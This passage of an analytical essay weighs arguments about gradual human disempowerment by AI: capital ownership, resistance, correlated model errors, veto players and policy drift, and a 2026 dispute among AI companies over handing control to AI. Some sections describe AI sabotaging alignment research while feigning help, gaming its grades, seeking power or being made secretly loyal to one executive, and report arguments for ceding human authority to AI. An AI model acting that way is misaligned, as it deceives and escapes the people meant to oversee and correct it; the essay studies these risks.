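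Assadi also says when his argument would fail. A single AI that surpassed everyone else would have nobody to fear, and AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rules. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without more chips, at 5–10%. He thinks people are safest if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories.)

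One of Assadi's own examples weakens his argument. The Cherokees had adopted more modern farming and signed treaties with the United States, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a damaging mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. Even if it was a mistake, the government made it, and white landowners don't seem to have worried that they would be next. This suggests that people can keep investing while the state seizes another group's property, as long as they believe their own is safe.

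Even perfectly secure property rights would protect only what people already own. They would not stop people's share from shrinking, as it does in the example of the old and new economies.

### Who owns the capital, and what owning it allows

Many people own very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42% owned no stocks. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a modest house does not help build or run robots. Small investors are also shut out of many young private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to about 19% now.

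If the distribution of capital doesn't change, owning capital would protect a minority well but give many people almost no protection. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, and argues only that some humans would still have it. Everyone else would depend on the state for redistribution. This would be riskier for them than depending on the state is for workers today, because someone who can work may recover from a theft or an unfair law, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits may not.

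Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing the income from an automated economy by how much control each gives citizens:

| Scheme | What citizens receive | How they can influence firms |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | By voting for politicians, who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Also through the state's rights as a shareholder |
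| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Also by voting those shares themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down some machines | Also by switching the machines off, much as strikers withdraw their labour |

They include the kill switches mainly to illustrate how far the idea could go. They also think it may be too fatalistic to assume that basic income can't last. Rich countries already support pensioners through taxes, and a rich citizen who evades those taxes faces a legal system that the other taxpayers fund. Such an arrangement could continue indefinitely, though a shock could upset it.

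Owning shares doesn't guarantee much influence. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* points out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns substantial stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. Norway's dependence on those companies has discouraged its government from acting on climate change. A country that relied on dividends from AI companies might be similarly reluctant to restrain them.

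### People who fight back

People who are losing out may also resist, and this check doesn't depend on ownership. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the main gradual scenarios leave this resistance out. Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops, but he says they all reinforce the danger. In his view, both accounts treat society as passive, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and sometimes revolt.

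Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider how governments, markets and public opinion correct one another, and they explain why they expect this to fail. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict. They mostly assume that automated police and surveillance would contain a revolt.

Jedlička's main historical examples are from England. In 1811 and 1812, Luddite textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their trade. In the Swing Riots, which he dates to 1830–1834, farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was "often short-lived". The revolts are good evidence that people mobilise against machines that take their work, but not that they win, since mechanisation continued after both.

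Jedlička thinks today's workers may do better, because many of those AI threatens are highly skilled and well placed to organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. But the studios still needed their scripts, so such resistance has to come early, while employers still depend on the workers.

Resistance to advanced AI may well come early. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI change society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives. A prediction that AI will disempower everyone could then turn out false because it frightened people into preventing that outcome. Some resistance already takes the form of local ballots, and some may work through formal vetoes.

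He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, which may help it absorb job losses. China's Communist Party can restrict AI directly, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Single decisions can have lasting effects. In 1846 a British law settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War sped up the adoption of a standard width that replaced more than twenty others. If countries make different early choices about AI, disempowerment is less likely to happen everywhere at once, and people could compare the results. But a bad choice could be as hard to undo as a good one, and countries that restrain AI would still have to compete with those that don't.

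Resistance can also provoke repression. Duvenaud imagines a society in which 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. He thinks the state would restrict their freedoms, because it would collapse if they could protest as freely as people can today. The restrictions would also harm the state less than they would now, because it would no longer need people to travel freely to work. Jedlička also thinks a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may form a powerful bloc to defend it.

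Others may not feel that they are losing anything. In The New Republic, an experienced software engineer describes the job as managing AI agents that write and test the code. The article treats this as the displacement of several years of skill, but the engineer seemed proud. Earlier concentrations of capital provoked workers into founding labour organisations such as the Knights of Labor, but people won't organise against a change they experience as a promotion. One anecdote is weak evidence of how most workers feel.

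Jedlička presents his historical cases as aids to thinking, not as forecasts. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. A late revolt would be the hardest to win, because by then people might have little left to withhold.

### Whether the many are really many

Having many actors can protect people even if the actors never oppose one another, because when one makes a mistake, another can catch it. Chin and colleagues credit this variety with helping humanity survive past shocks. The benefit depends heavily on the actors' failures being unrelated.

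Suppose ten institutions, such as courts, banks and regulators, each look for the same danger, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If they later rely on AI models to look for it, all those that use the same model will miss the danger if that model misses it.

| What the ten institutions rely on | Chance that all ten miss the danger |
|---|---|
| Ten unrelated methods | About 1 in 10 million |
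| Three AI models with unrelated errors | 1 in 125 |
| One AI model | 1 in 5 |

Every row still has ten institutions. They may have different owners, budgets and legal powers, and an outsider who counted them would notice no change.

As the opening section noted, three companies already account for most business use of language models through programming interfaces. This suggests that the second row of the table is closer to the truth than the first, at least for decisions that institutions delegate to AI. It doesn't show how far any particular court or ministry depends on one model.

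Even the second row may be too hopeful, because different companies' models make similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on four-option questions would match only a third of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which institutions are most likely to use for important decisions.

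This evidence shows that switching to another supplier provides less independence than it seems to. It doesn't show how often courts or banks would fail together, because it comes from benchmark questions with known answers and covers only those that both models got wrong. Gradient Institute warns that such failures are also hard to spot, because systems that share a blind spot will all agree, and people usually take agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

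Shared errors also weaken Cowen's point about DeepSeek. Cheap copies spread ownership, but a copy has the same flaws as the original. Thousands of people could each own an AI and compete without ever colluding, while their systems all made the same mistake. If the systems all underestimated the risks of delegating, for example, they would give every owner the same bad advice.

However, people who use the same model can still be rivals. Two lawyers can use the same model to argue opposite sides of a case, and each will look hard for errors in the other's argument. Rival interests therefore still provide a check on any error that at least one side can recognise. Countries' models also differ in some respects. Jedlička cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, as one would expect from Chinese rules. But developers or governments chose that difference deliberately,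 and models that refuse different questions can still share errors that nobody has noticed.

Institutions could restore some variety by keeping human reviewers, using fixed rules for some checks, and choosing models with different training. Gradient Institute recommends all of these but expects them to reduce consistency or efficiency somewhat. An institution that chose a less popular model to add variety would bear that loss itself, while much of the benefit would go to others.

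## The view that the danger is misaligned AI or rule by a few

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their work. But he thinks it unlikely that everyone would lose it, including the presidents and company chiefs who command the AI, unless the AI were misaligned. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of understanding two other dangers, misaligned AI and power concentration, in which a small group decides and most others have lost their influence.

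### Why someone would stay in charge

Davidson doesn't define "aligned" precisely, but his argument depends on AI that serves the people who own or command it and tells them the truth. If AI falls well short of that, the main danger is the familiar one of systems that seek power for themselves, and competition adds to it by pushing firms and states to rely on systems they can't trust. If AI meets the standard, its owners collect the income from capital and officials keep command of the state, so some humans remain in charge, though everyone else may lose out badly.

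Davidson finds it hard to picture how those humans would lose power. The United States, China and a few companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If these leaders had truthful AI advisers far more intelligent than any human, the advisers would warn them that their present course would end in their own removal. The leaders would then have strong reason to change course, and he expects them to reach an agreement because there are so few of them. Even if they failed to agree, he imagines them waiting in a bunker, or as scanned copies of their brains, while their AI systems competed ferociously, and then taking charge of whatever their side had won.

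In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. By that ratio, if those other dangers had a 20% chance, this one would have a 2% chance, which is still a lot for a loss that affects everyone.

The argument assumes that leaders want to keep control indefinitely. One reply to Davidson is that a ruler might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for giving AI full control of his domain afterwards. If enough rulers made that bargain, others might have to do the same, since a leader who falls behind now would have nothing to protect later.

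### Why partly aligned AI may not last

Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI is partly aligned, meaning it doesn't seek power but never quite serves people's interests either. Davidson doubts this state could last. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and he expects people to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each doing more than a century's worth of human thinking each year.

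Davidson expects one of two end states, though he allows that partial alignment might persist instead. If the first systems are aligned well enough to do useful alignment research, they help to build better systems, which do better research, until little misalignment remains. Otherwise the research makes little progress. The systems may be sabotaging it while pretending to help, which is the familiar danger. Or they may aim only for good marks for their work. Davidson thinks people would probably notice that, because such systems would have no reason to keep hiding what they had done after getting their marks. Attempts to fix the problem might then succeed, or might produce a system that seeks power on a global scale.

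This depends on whether each generation of AI ends up further from partial alignment than the last or closer to it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose alignment is scored from 0 to 100 and each generation ends up 1.5 times as far from the midpoint as the last. A system that starts at 55 then leads to a fully aligned one after six generations, and a system that starts at 45 leads to a completely misaligned one just as fast. But if each generation ends up only half as far from the midpoint, both lines of systems settle near 50 and stay partly aligned. Davidson himself suggests that this could happen if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its activities more complex, which he thinks it might.

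### Davidson's case against his own view

Davidson then tries to build the best opposing case. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for particular customers. The systems partly pursue aims of their own, though they don't seek power, and people who use them anyway get ahead. In the extreme, anyone who wants to compete has to deploy systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own aims and leave the rest to their owner.

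People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Some decide that AI is humanity's rightful successor, and others claim not to care what happens in 20 years. Most prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. People who see the danger are less keen to start AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Hundreds of company owners and officials would have to agree to stop, but they don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to try hard. Countries also can't easily verify that a rival's AI will keep its promises.

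A second version leaves out misalignment. Companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, and truthful systems make the companies look bad. Governments also want AI that justifies their actions. Eventually the companies believe their own claims, so even their leaders have no adviser who would warn them of a catastrophe. A few people who insist on the truth could keep their wealth by having aligned AI manage it, but they would own less than 1% of all wealth and would lose any vote on how to use the rest.

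Davidson found the second version more convincing than he had expected. He accepts that both versions are coherent but still thinks they are unlikely. Cultures often change radically because an older generation dies off, and he doesn't expect that to happen here. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and this may carry over to questions they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful systems for their own use.

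This last point supports his argument most, because the argument requires only that a few dozen powerful people have an honest adviser. But rulers have always been able to hire honest advisers, and many have preferred flatterers.

### Aligned with whom

Jan Kulveit replied that Davidson's dilemma depends on an ambiguity in the word "aligned". In one fairly common sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI is aligned in this sense and no small group ends up in charge. "Aligned" can also mean doing what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought about it for longer. Kulveit agrees that the danger requires AI to be misaligned in this second sense.

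An AI can meet the first standard without protecting humanity's long-term interests, just as the ten firms' systems did what their owners wanted while the firms harmed one another.

Kulveit also rejects the idea that a few dozen people control states and large companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them, and he expects institutions to align their AI with institutional interests. If the American government's AI served the state in general, officials would end up approving decisions they no longer really made. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

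Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI serving the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. One possible answer is that an institution's working aims differ from its formal ones. A tax office exists to fund public services, but its managers may judge staff by how much they collect. An AI that learned from the office's records could faithfully pursue that target, and an official who objected would have to explain why the office should collect less.

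Ownership may not determine who influences whom, either. Kulveit claims that anonymous social media accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that humans would still own the AI systems that produced culture. That is true, but an owner who runs such a system for profit may let it publish whatever attracts the most attention.

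Kulveit and Davidson disagree less than they seem to, because Davidson would call much of the AI that Kulveit calls aligned partly aligned. They differ mainly over whether an AI that satisfies its developer would also warn that developer about distant dangers, and whether the developer could act on the warning. Even with Kulveit's meaning of "aligned" spelled out, Davidson worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

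### How a few could come to rule without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who works with Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation, has studied the other half of his dilemma, rule by a few. In *Extreme power concentration*, she writes that power is already concentrated. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are together worth over $1 trillion. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration, similar to what has happened before in history. She expects far more extreme concentration if AI can do most or all human work.

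Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hadshar thinks AI would free the powerful from needing other people, who may refuse to cooperate. She adds that AI would make it easier to turn money into work. Employers have to find people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, but AI workers are easy to copy. Rich people could therefore get much more done and use the results to become richer.

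Hadshar expects this to combine with deliberate attempts to seize power. For example, a company chief might secretly make an AI system loyal to him and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors, including those the company sells to the government and the army. She also worries that people will lose the ability to understand what is happening, either because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them.

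In her story about the United States, elections continue. Political parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the technology companies that run it have biased it towards candidates who approve of them. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

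Almost everyone would lose power in such a world, including many of today's elites, but Hadshar thinks they may still fail to prevent it. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarises Hadshar's reasons. Checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. War or unemployment may distract people, and a permanent shift in power may look like ordinary corruption. Some of the elite may make so much from their investments that they lose interest in resisting. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI too, so that the executive doesn't have it to itself.

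The story is plausible in outline, but it depends on voters not noticing or not minding. A party that the companies had shut out would have a strong reason to alert them. It would need an independent way to reach the public, which is why Hadshar emphasizes people's ability to understand events.

Davidson adds that power could concentrate even if nobody sought it. Owners could let markets and culture take their course while everyone else lost influence. He worries more about coups, because they would leave power with fewer people.

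### Whether rule by a few means that humanity has lost control

Whether humanity has lost control when a few hundred people rule with the help of AI depends on what "humanity" means. Humans, rather than machines, are still in control, but people as a group have lost collective control because most of them can no longer help to set or change shared goals.

| Outcome | Leaders can set goals and reach them | People as a group can |
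|---|---|---|
| AI seizes power | No | No |
| Everyone is gradually disempowered | No | No |
| A few people rule with aligned AI | Yes | No |
| A democracy uses aligned AI | Yes | Yes |

Davidson argues that aligned AI is unlikely to lead to the second outcome, but he considers the third a serious risk. The third would still leave people outside the elite without control.

For Chin and colleagues, being in control requires people to achieve their goals reliably. A population that gets everything it wants from a benevolent ruler is closer to being lucky than to being in control, because it depends on the ruler's continued goodwill. Hadshar thinks even a comfortable welfare state of this kind would be much worse than it could have been with proper representation and deliberation.

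A remedy for one danger can make the other worse, as with an off switch that only a handful of people hold. Training AI to obey its owner perfectly would protect the owner from AI that seeks power, but it would give a would-be dictator soldiers and officials who never refuse an order. Training AI to refuse some orders would make a dictator's task harder, but people would have to rely on the AI's judgement about which to refuse.

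### When delegation increases control

Davidson thinks critics are too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. In his view, humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could do better on every count. Letting it decide could increase people's "effective control", and he thinks refusing could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge once such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

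People can delegate decisions about means and keep collective control, provided that they can still change the goal. A town that lets an AI operate its flood defences may stay dry more reliably than one whose council votes on each gate. Its residents then have more control over whether their homes flood, although they make fewer decisions. They lose control if they can no longer tell the system to protect the school before the golf course, or if only the golf club can set its priorities. Whether people would notice in time that they had lost the ability to change the goal is a separate question.

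Davidson's comparison with a child is also incomplete. Parents decide for a ten-year-old partly so that the child can grow up to make their own decisions, whereas people might never catch up with AI. Adults are allowed to make bad decisions about their own lives, even when someone wiser could decide for them.

### The public dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much control to hand over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard that October about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this because they think it is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. Ball turned the lecture into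 an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, the writer Scott Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would then delegate the goal as well as the means. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes his proposal and objects that humanity would survive without deciding its own future. She also asks how most people could have consented to such a regime.

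In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

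Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AI might lead research teams and give humans orders. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide, which came out in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

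Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, although he has backed technology to enhance human brains so that people keep an advantage.

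Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called the first "a terrible idea".

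Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Anthropic's CEO as saying that giving AI more freedom is "clearly desirable in many cases". His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, and limiting how independently AI can build more powerful AI. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by the reporting he disputed.

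Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, pointed out that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the post consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Some of the remarks Mills listed do concern particular tasks. Distributing an economy's resources is much closer to governing, though Amodei raised it only as one possibility.

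Amodei's distinction would rule out a deliberate transfer of authority but is less useful against a gradual one. If politicians came to rely on AI to write and interpret laws, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, each request to the AI could still count as a separate task. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years, people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

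OpenAI's more specific proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and add safeguards before each increase in capability. Mowshowitz thinks the companies know that a handover is unpopular but have nothing better to offer. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. He also discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor other AI and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path.

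Altman, Amodei and Wang all reject rule by AI, but "human control" doesn't specify which humans they mean. Amodei appeals to democratic processes and OpenAI to individual agency, which both suggest a wide group. But if a few companies set the limits on AI by themselves, humans would control it even though most people had no say.

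## Whether veto points and diffuse interests protect human control

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang could change their minds about keeping humans in charge, and few people outside their companies would have a say. Laws and constitutions are slower and harder to change because many people have to agree first. If a parliament, a president and a court must all approve a transfer of authority to AI, any one of them can stop it. This might protect human control even if nobody set out to defend it.

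Most people don't hold a veto, however, and have to rely on someone who does. Their stake in human control is usually a diffuse interest, spread so thinly over many people that few have reason to organise for it.

### Why many vetoes make change hard

The political scientist George Tsebelis's general theory of how hard it is to change policy starts from veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change (Tsebelis 1995, *Decision Making in Political Systems*). In the United States these are the House, the Senate and the president. In a country with a coalition government, they are mainly the parties in the coalition. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, therefore makes the unusual choice to group the United States with Italy, because both have many veto players, and Britain with Greece, because each has only one.

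A veto player agrees to a change only if it prefers the result to what it already has. *Vetospieler und Institutionen* (Ganghof and Schulze 2015) gives the example of a party that wants a tax rate of 50% when the current rate is 40%. The party would accept 55%, which is closer to its goal, and reject 35%. It would be indifferent between 60% and the current rate, since both are 10 points from its goal.

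A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that could pass the "winset". If the winset is small, only small changes are possible, and if it is empty, no change is possible. He calls this difficulty of changing existing rules policy stability. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it.

For example, suppose a welfare agency uses AI to help decide claims. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means officials make all the decisions and 10 means AI makes them all. Three veto players want 2, 5 and 8, and each prefers outcomes nearer its own point. The table shows which outcomes could replace the present rule, depending on where that rule falls on the scale and who has a veto.

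| Present rule | Veto players at 2 and 5 | Veto players at 2 and 8 | Veto players at 2, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 4 | None | None | None |
| 7 | Between 3 and 7 | None | None |
| 10 | Between 0 and 10 | Between 6 and 10 | Between 6 and 10 |

A rule at 4 can't be changed, because the player at 2 would accept only a lower number and the players at 5 and 8 only a higher one. This protects people who fear the agency will hand over more decisions to AI, but it also blocks those who think 4 is already too much.

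The distance between the players also affects which changes they can agree on. If the existing rule is at 10, players at 2 and 5 could agree on anything between 0 and 10, but players at 2 and 8 only on something between 6 and 10.

The last two columns are identical because the player at 5 prefers any change that the players at 2 and 8 both prefer to the present rule. Once those two have vetoes, giving one to the player at 5 makes no difference. Tsebelis (2000) calls this absorption in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading, because a second chamber run by the same party as the first may have full legal power to refuse changes but never want to use it.

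James Madison made a similar point in defence of the American Senate, arguing that two chambers are less likely to join in a sinister scheme the more they differ from each other. A would-be ruler then has to win over people who want different things, which is the best argument for vetoes as a protection against power concentration.

Tsebelis says that whether people should want policy stability depends on whether they like the status quo. He cites research on government budgets which found that countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing patterns, with Italy continuing to run high deficits and Switzerland low ones. He also notes that the ability to act quickly becomes valuable when an outside shock, such as the oil crisis of the 1970s, disrupts something that was working well. The arrival of AI that can do most human work would be a much larger shock than the oil crisis.

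### What the evidence from Western Europe shows

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) tested the theory on labour law. He used an International Labour Organization database and a legal encyclopedia to identify laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He compared the number of significant laws each government produced with the ideological distance between its veto players.

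Tsebelis found that governments whose veto players were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from the one before. He also found that countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but that most of these were minor.

Tsebelis's test used only 75 significant laws, an average of five per country, according to *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017). When Tsebelis analyzed each type of government separately, the result was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

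Angelova and colleagues therefore collected far more data. They read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, checked them against reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and recorded about 5,600 reforms. These covered social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 Western European countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s.

Across all governments, they found no effect of ideological distance on the number of reforms, but they did find one in minimal winning coalitions. There, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed closely to about 14 when they were furthest apart. They suggest that Tsebelis counts the wrong parties in other governments. A coalition with more parties than it needs for a majority can outvote one of them, and a minority government needs help from opposition parties, which he doesn't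 count.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Angelova and colleagues counted every concrete measure, even a five-day waiting period for unemployment benefit. If divided governments pass more minor laws, as Tsebelis reports, such a count could hide a shortage of major ones. But this doesn't explain why Tsebelis's own result was clear only for minimal winning coalitions. The safest conclusion is that a veto slows change when its holder's agreement is necessary, and that a formal place in government is weak evidence of that necessity.

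Vetoes may also block more than the theory predicts. Ganghof and Schulze point out that parties want votes and office as well as policies. An opposition party might prefer a proposal to the status quo but still reject it because the government would get the credit.

Economic downturns, on the other hand, seem to make reform easier. Angelova and colleagues found that governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. This is encouraging if AI causes a sudden, visible crisis, but less so if people lose influence gradually while the economy grows, because there may be no year bad enough to make the veto players agree.

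### Why a few can out-organise many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes are better at winning over officials than large groups with small ones. Large groups face the difficulty Hume saw in getting a thousand neighbours to drain a meadow, since each member would rather leave the work and expense to the others. In a small group, one member may gain enough from success to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile.

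Suppose a rule costs ten million people $20 each a year and earns five companies $30 million each. The people lose $200 million and the companies gain $150 million, so the country would be better off without the rule. If saving the rule takes a $10 million campaign, any one of the companies could pay for it alone and come out $20 million ahead. A campaign of the same size against the rule would need half a million people to give the full $20 that the rule costs them in a year.

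Large groups can still organise. Olson noted that many attract members by offering benefits that outsiders don't get, such as a trade union's insurance or legal help. Politicians looking for votes may also take up the cause of people who never organised. But these workarounds aren't always available.

Olson's argument doesn't always favour AI companies. They have a concentrated interest in light regulation, but doctors, lawyers and actors have a concentrated interest in keeping AI out of their work, and many already belong to strong professional bodies or unions. People defending their own jobs may therefore do more to preserve human control than people who care about humanity in general. This protection would be patchy, though, because it would cover only the occupations that organise well.

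Uncertainty can also block a change, even when most people would benefit. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose that 100 people vote on a reform, and 40 of them know that they will gain $1 each. The other 60 know that 20 of them will gain $1 and 40 will lose $1, but not which of them will gain. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 33 cents, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had gone ahead anyway, 60 people would have gained and voted to keep it.

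If people adopt a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, they can vote to repeal it, but if they reject one that would have helped, they never learn what they missed. Fernandez and Rodrik used this difference to explain why businesses in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan first opposed opening up to trade and later strongly supported it. Their argument assumes that the winners can't credibly promise to compensate the losers.

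Voters' uncertainty about how a reform would affect them could protect people from an open handover of control to AI. A bill to replace a country's judges with AI would frighten many voters who couldn't tell how it would affect them. But a bill to slow AI down would face the same difficulty, because a voter may not know whether it would save her job or delay a treatment she will need. Uncertainty favours whatever happens if no bill passes, which at present is mostly the continued spread of AI.

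### When a rule stays the same and its effect changes

Policy stability protects the wording of a rule, but circumstances can change the rule's effect, which is called drift. Suppose the welfare agency's rule is at 4, so AI may prepare each claim but an official must decide it. An official who handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. The agency then cuts its staff, and each official has to approve 960 claims a day, or one every 30 seconds. The agency is still obeying the law because officials sign every decision, but in practice AI now makes most of the decisions, so the rule's effect has drifted from 4 to 7.

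The players at 2 and 5 are both worse off, and both would accept anything between 3 and 7, including a return to 4. But the player at 8 was 4 away from its goal and is now only 1 away, so it blocks any move back toward 4. Drift gave that player a change from 4 to 7 that it could never have persuaded the others to make.

Further drift would not fix this. If the effect reached 10, the player at 8 would also want a repair, but all three could agree only on something between 6 and 10, so they would not restore the original 4. The result would depend on who made the proposal. The player at 2 would offer something just above 6, and the player at 8 would offer 8.

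The political scientist Jacob Hacker found this pattern in American social policy. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he argued that the main welfare programmes protected people less and less, because the risks people faced had changed and the programmes had not kept up. He agreed that most of the programmes had survived conservative attempts to cut them, which had led many researchers to conclude that the American welfare state was secure.

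Health insurance is one of his main examples. Many Americans got it through their employers, who could change what they offered without asking Congress. As costs rose, coverage fell sharply among lower-paid workers. In the early 1990s, reformers tried to have the government fill the gap, but a campaign by conservatives and affected industries defeated them. Researchers who looked only for changes in the law would have recorded no change, even though workers went on losing their insurance because Congress did not act.

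Hacker concludes that when circumstances are already weakening a popular programme, its opponents only have to block updates to it, not repeal it. He allows that some drift is accidental, since legislators may be busy or fail to see a change coming.

Vetoes therefore keep rules in place without preserving their results, and may even make bad results more likely. Galvin and Hacker (2020) report in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift is most common where there are many veto points, parties are far apart, and laws don't update automatically. For example, Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and had not changed it by the end of 2025, when it bought about a third less than in 2009.

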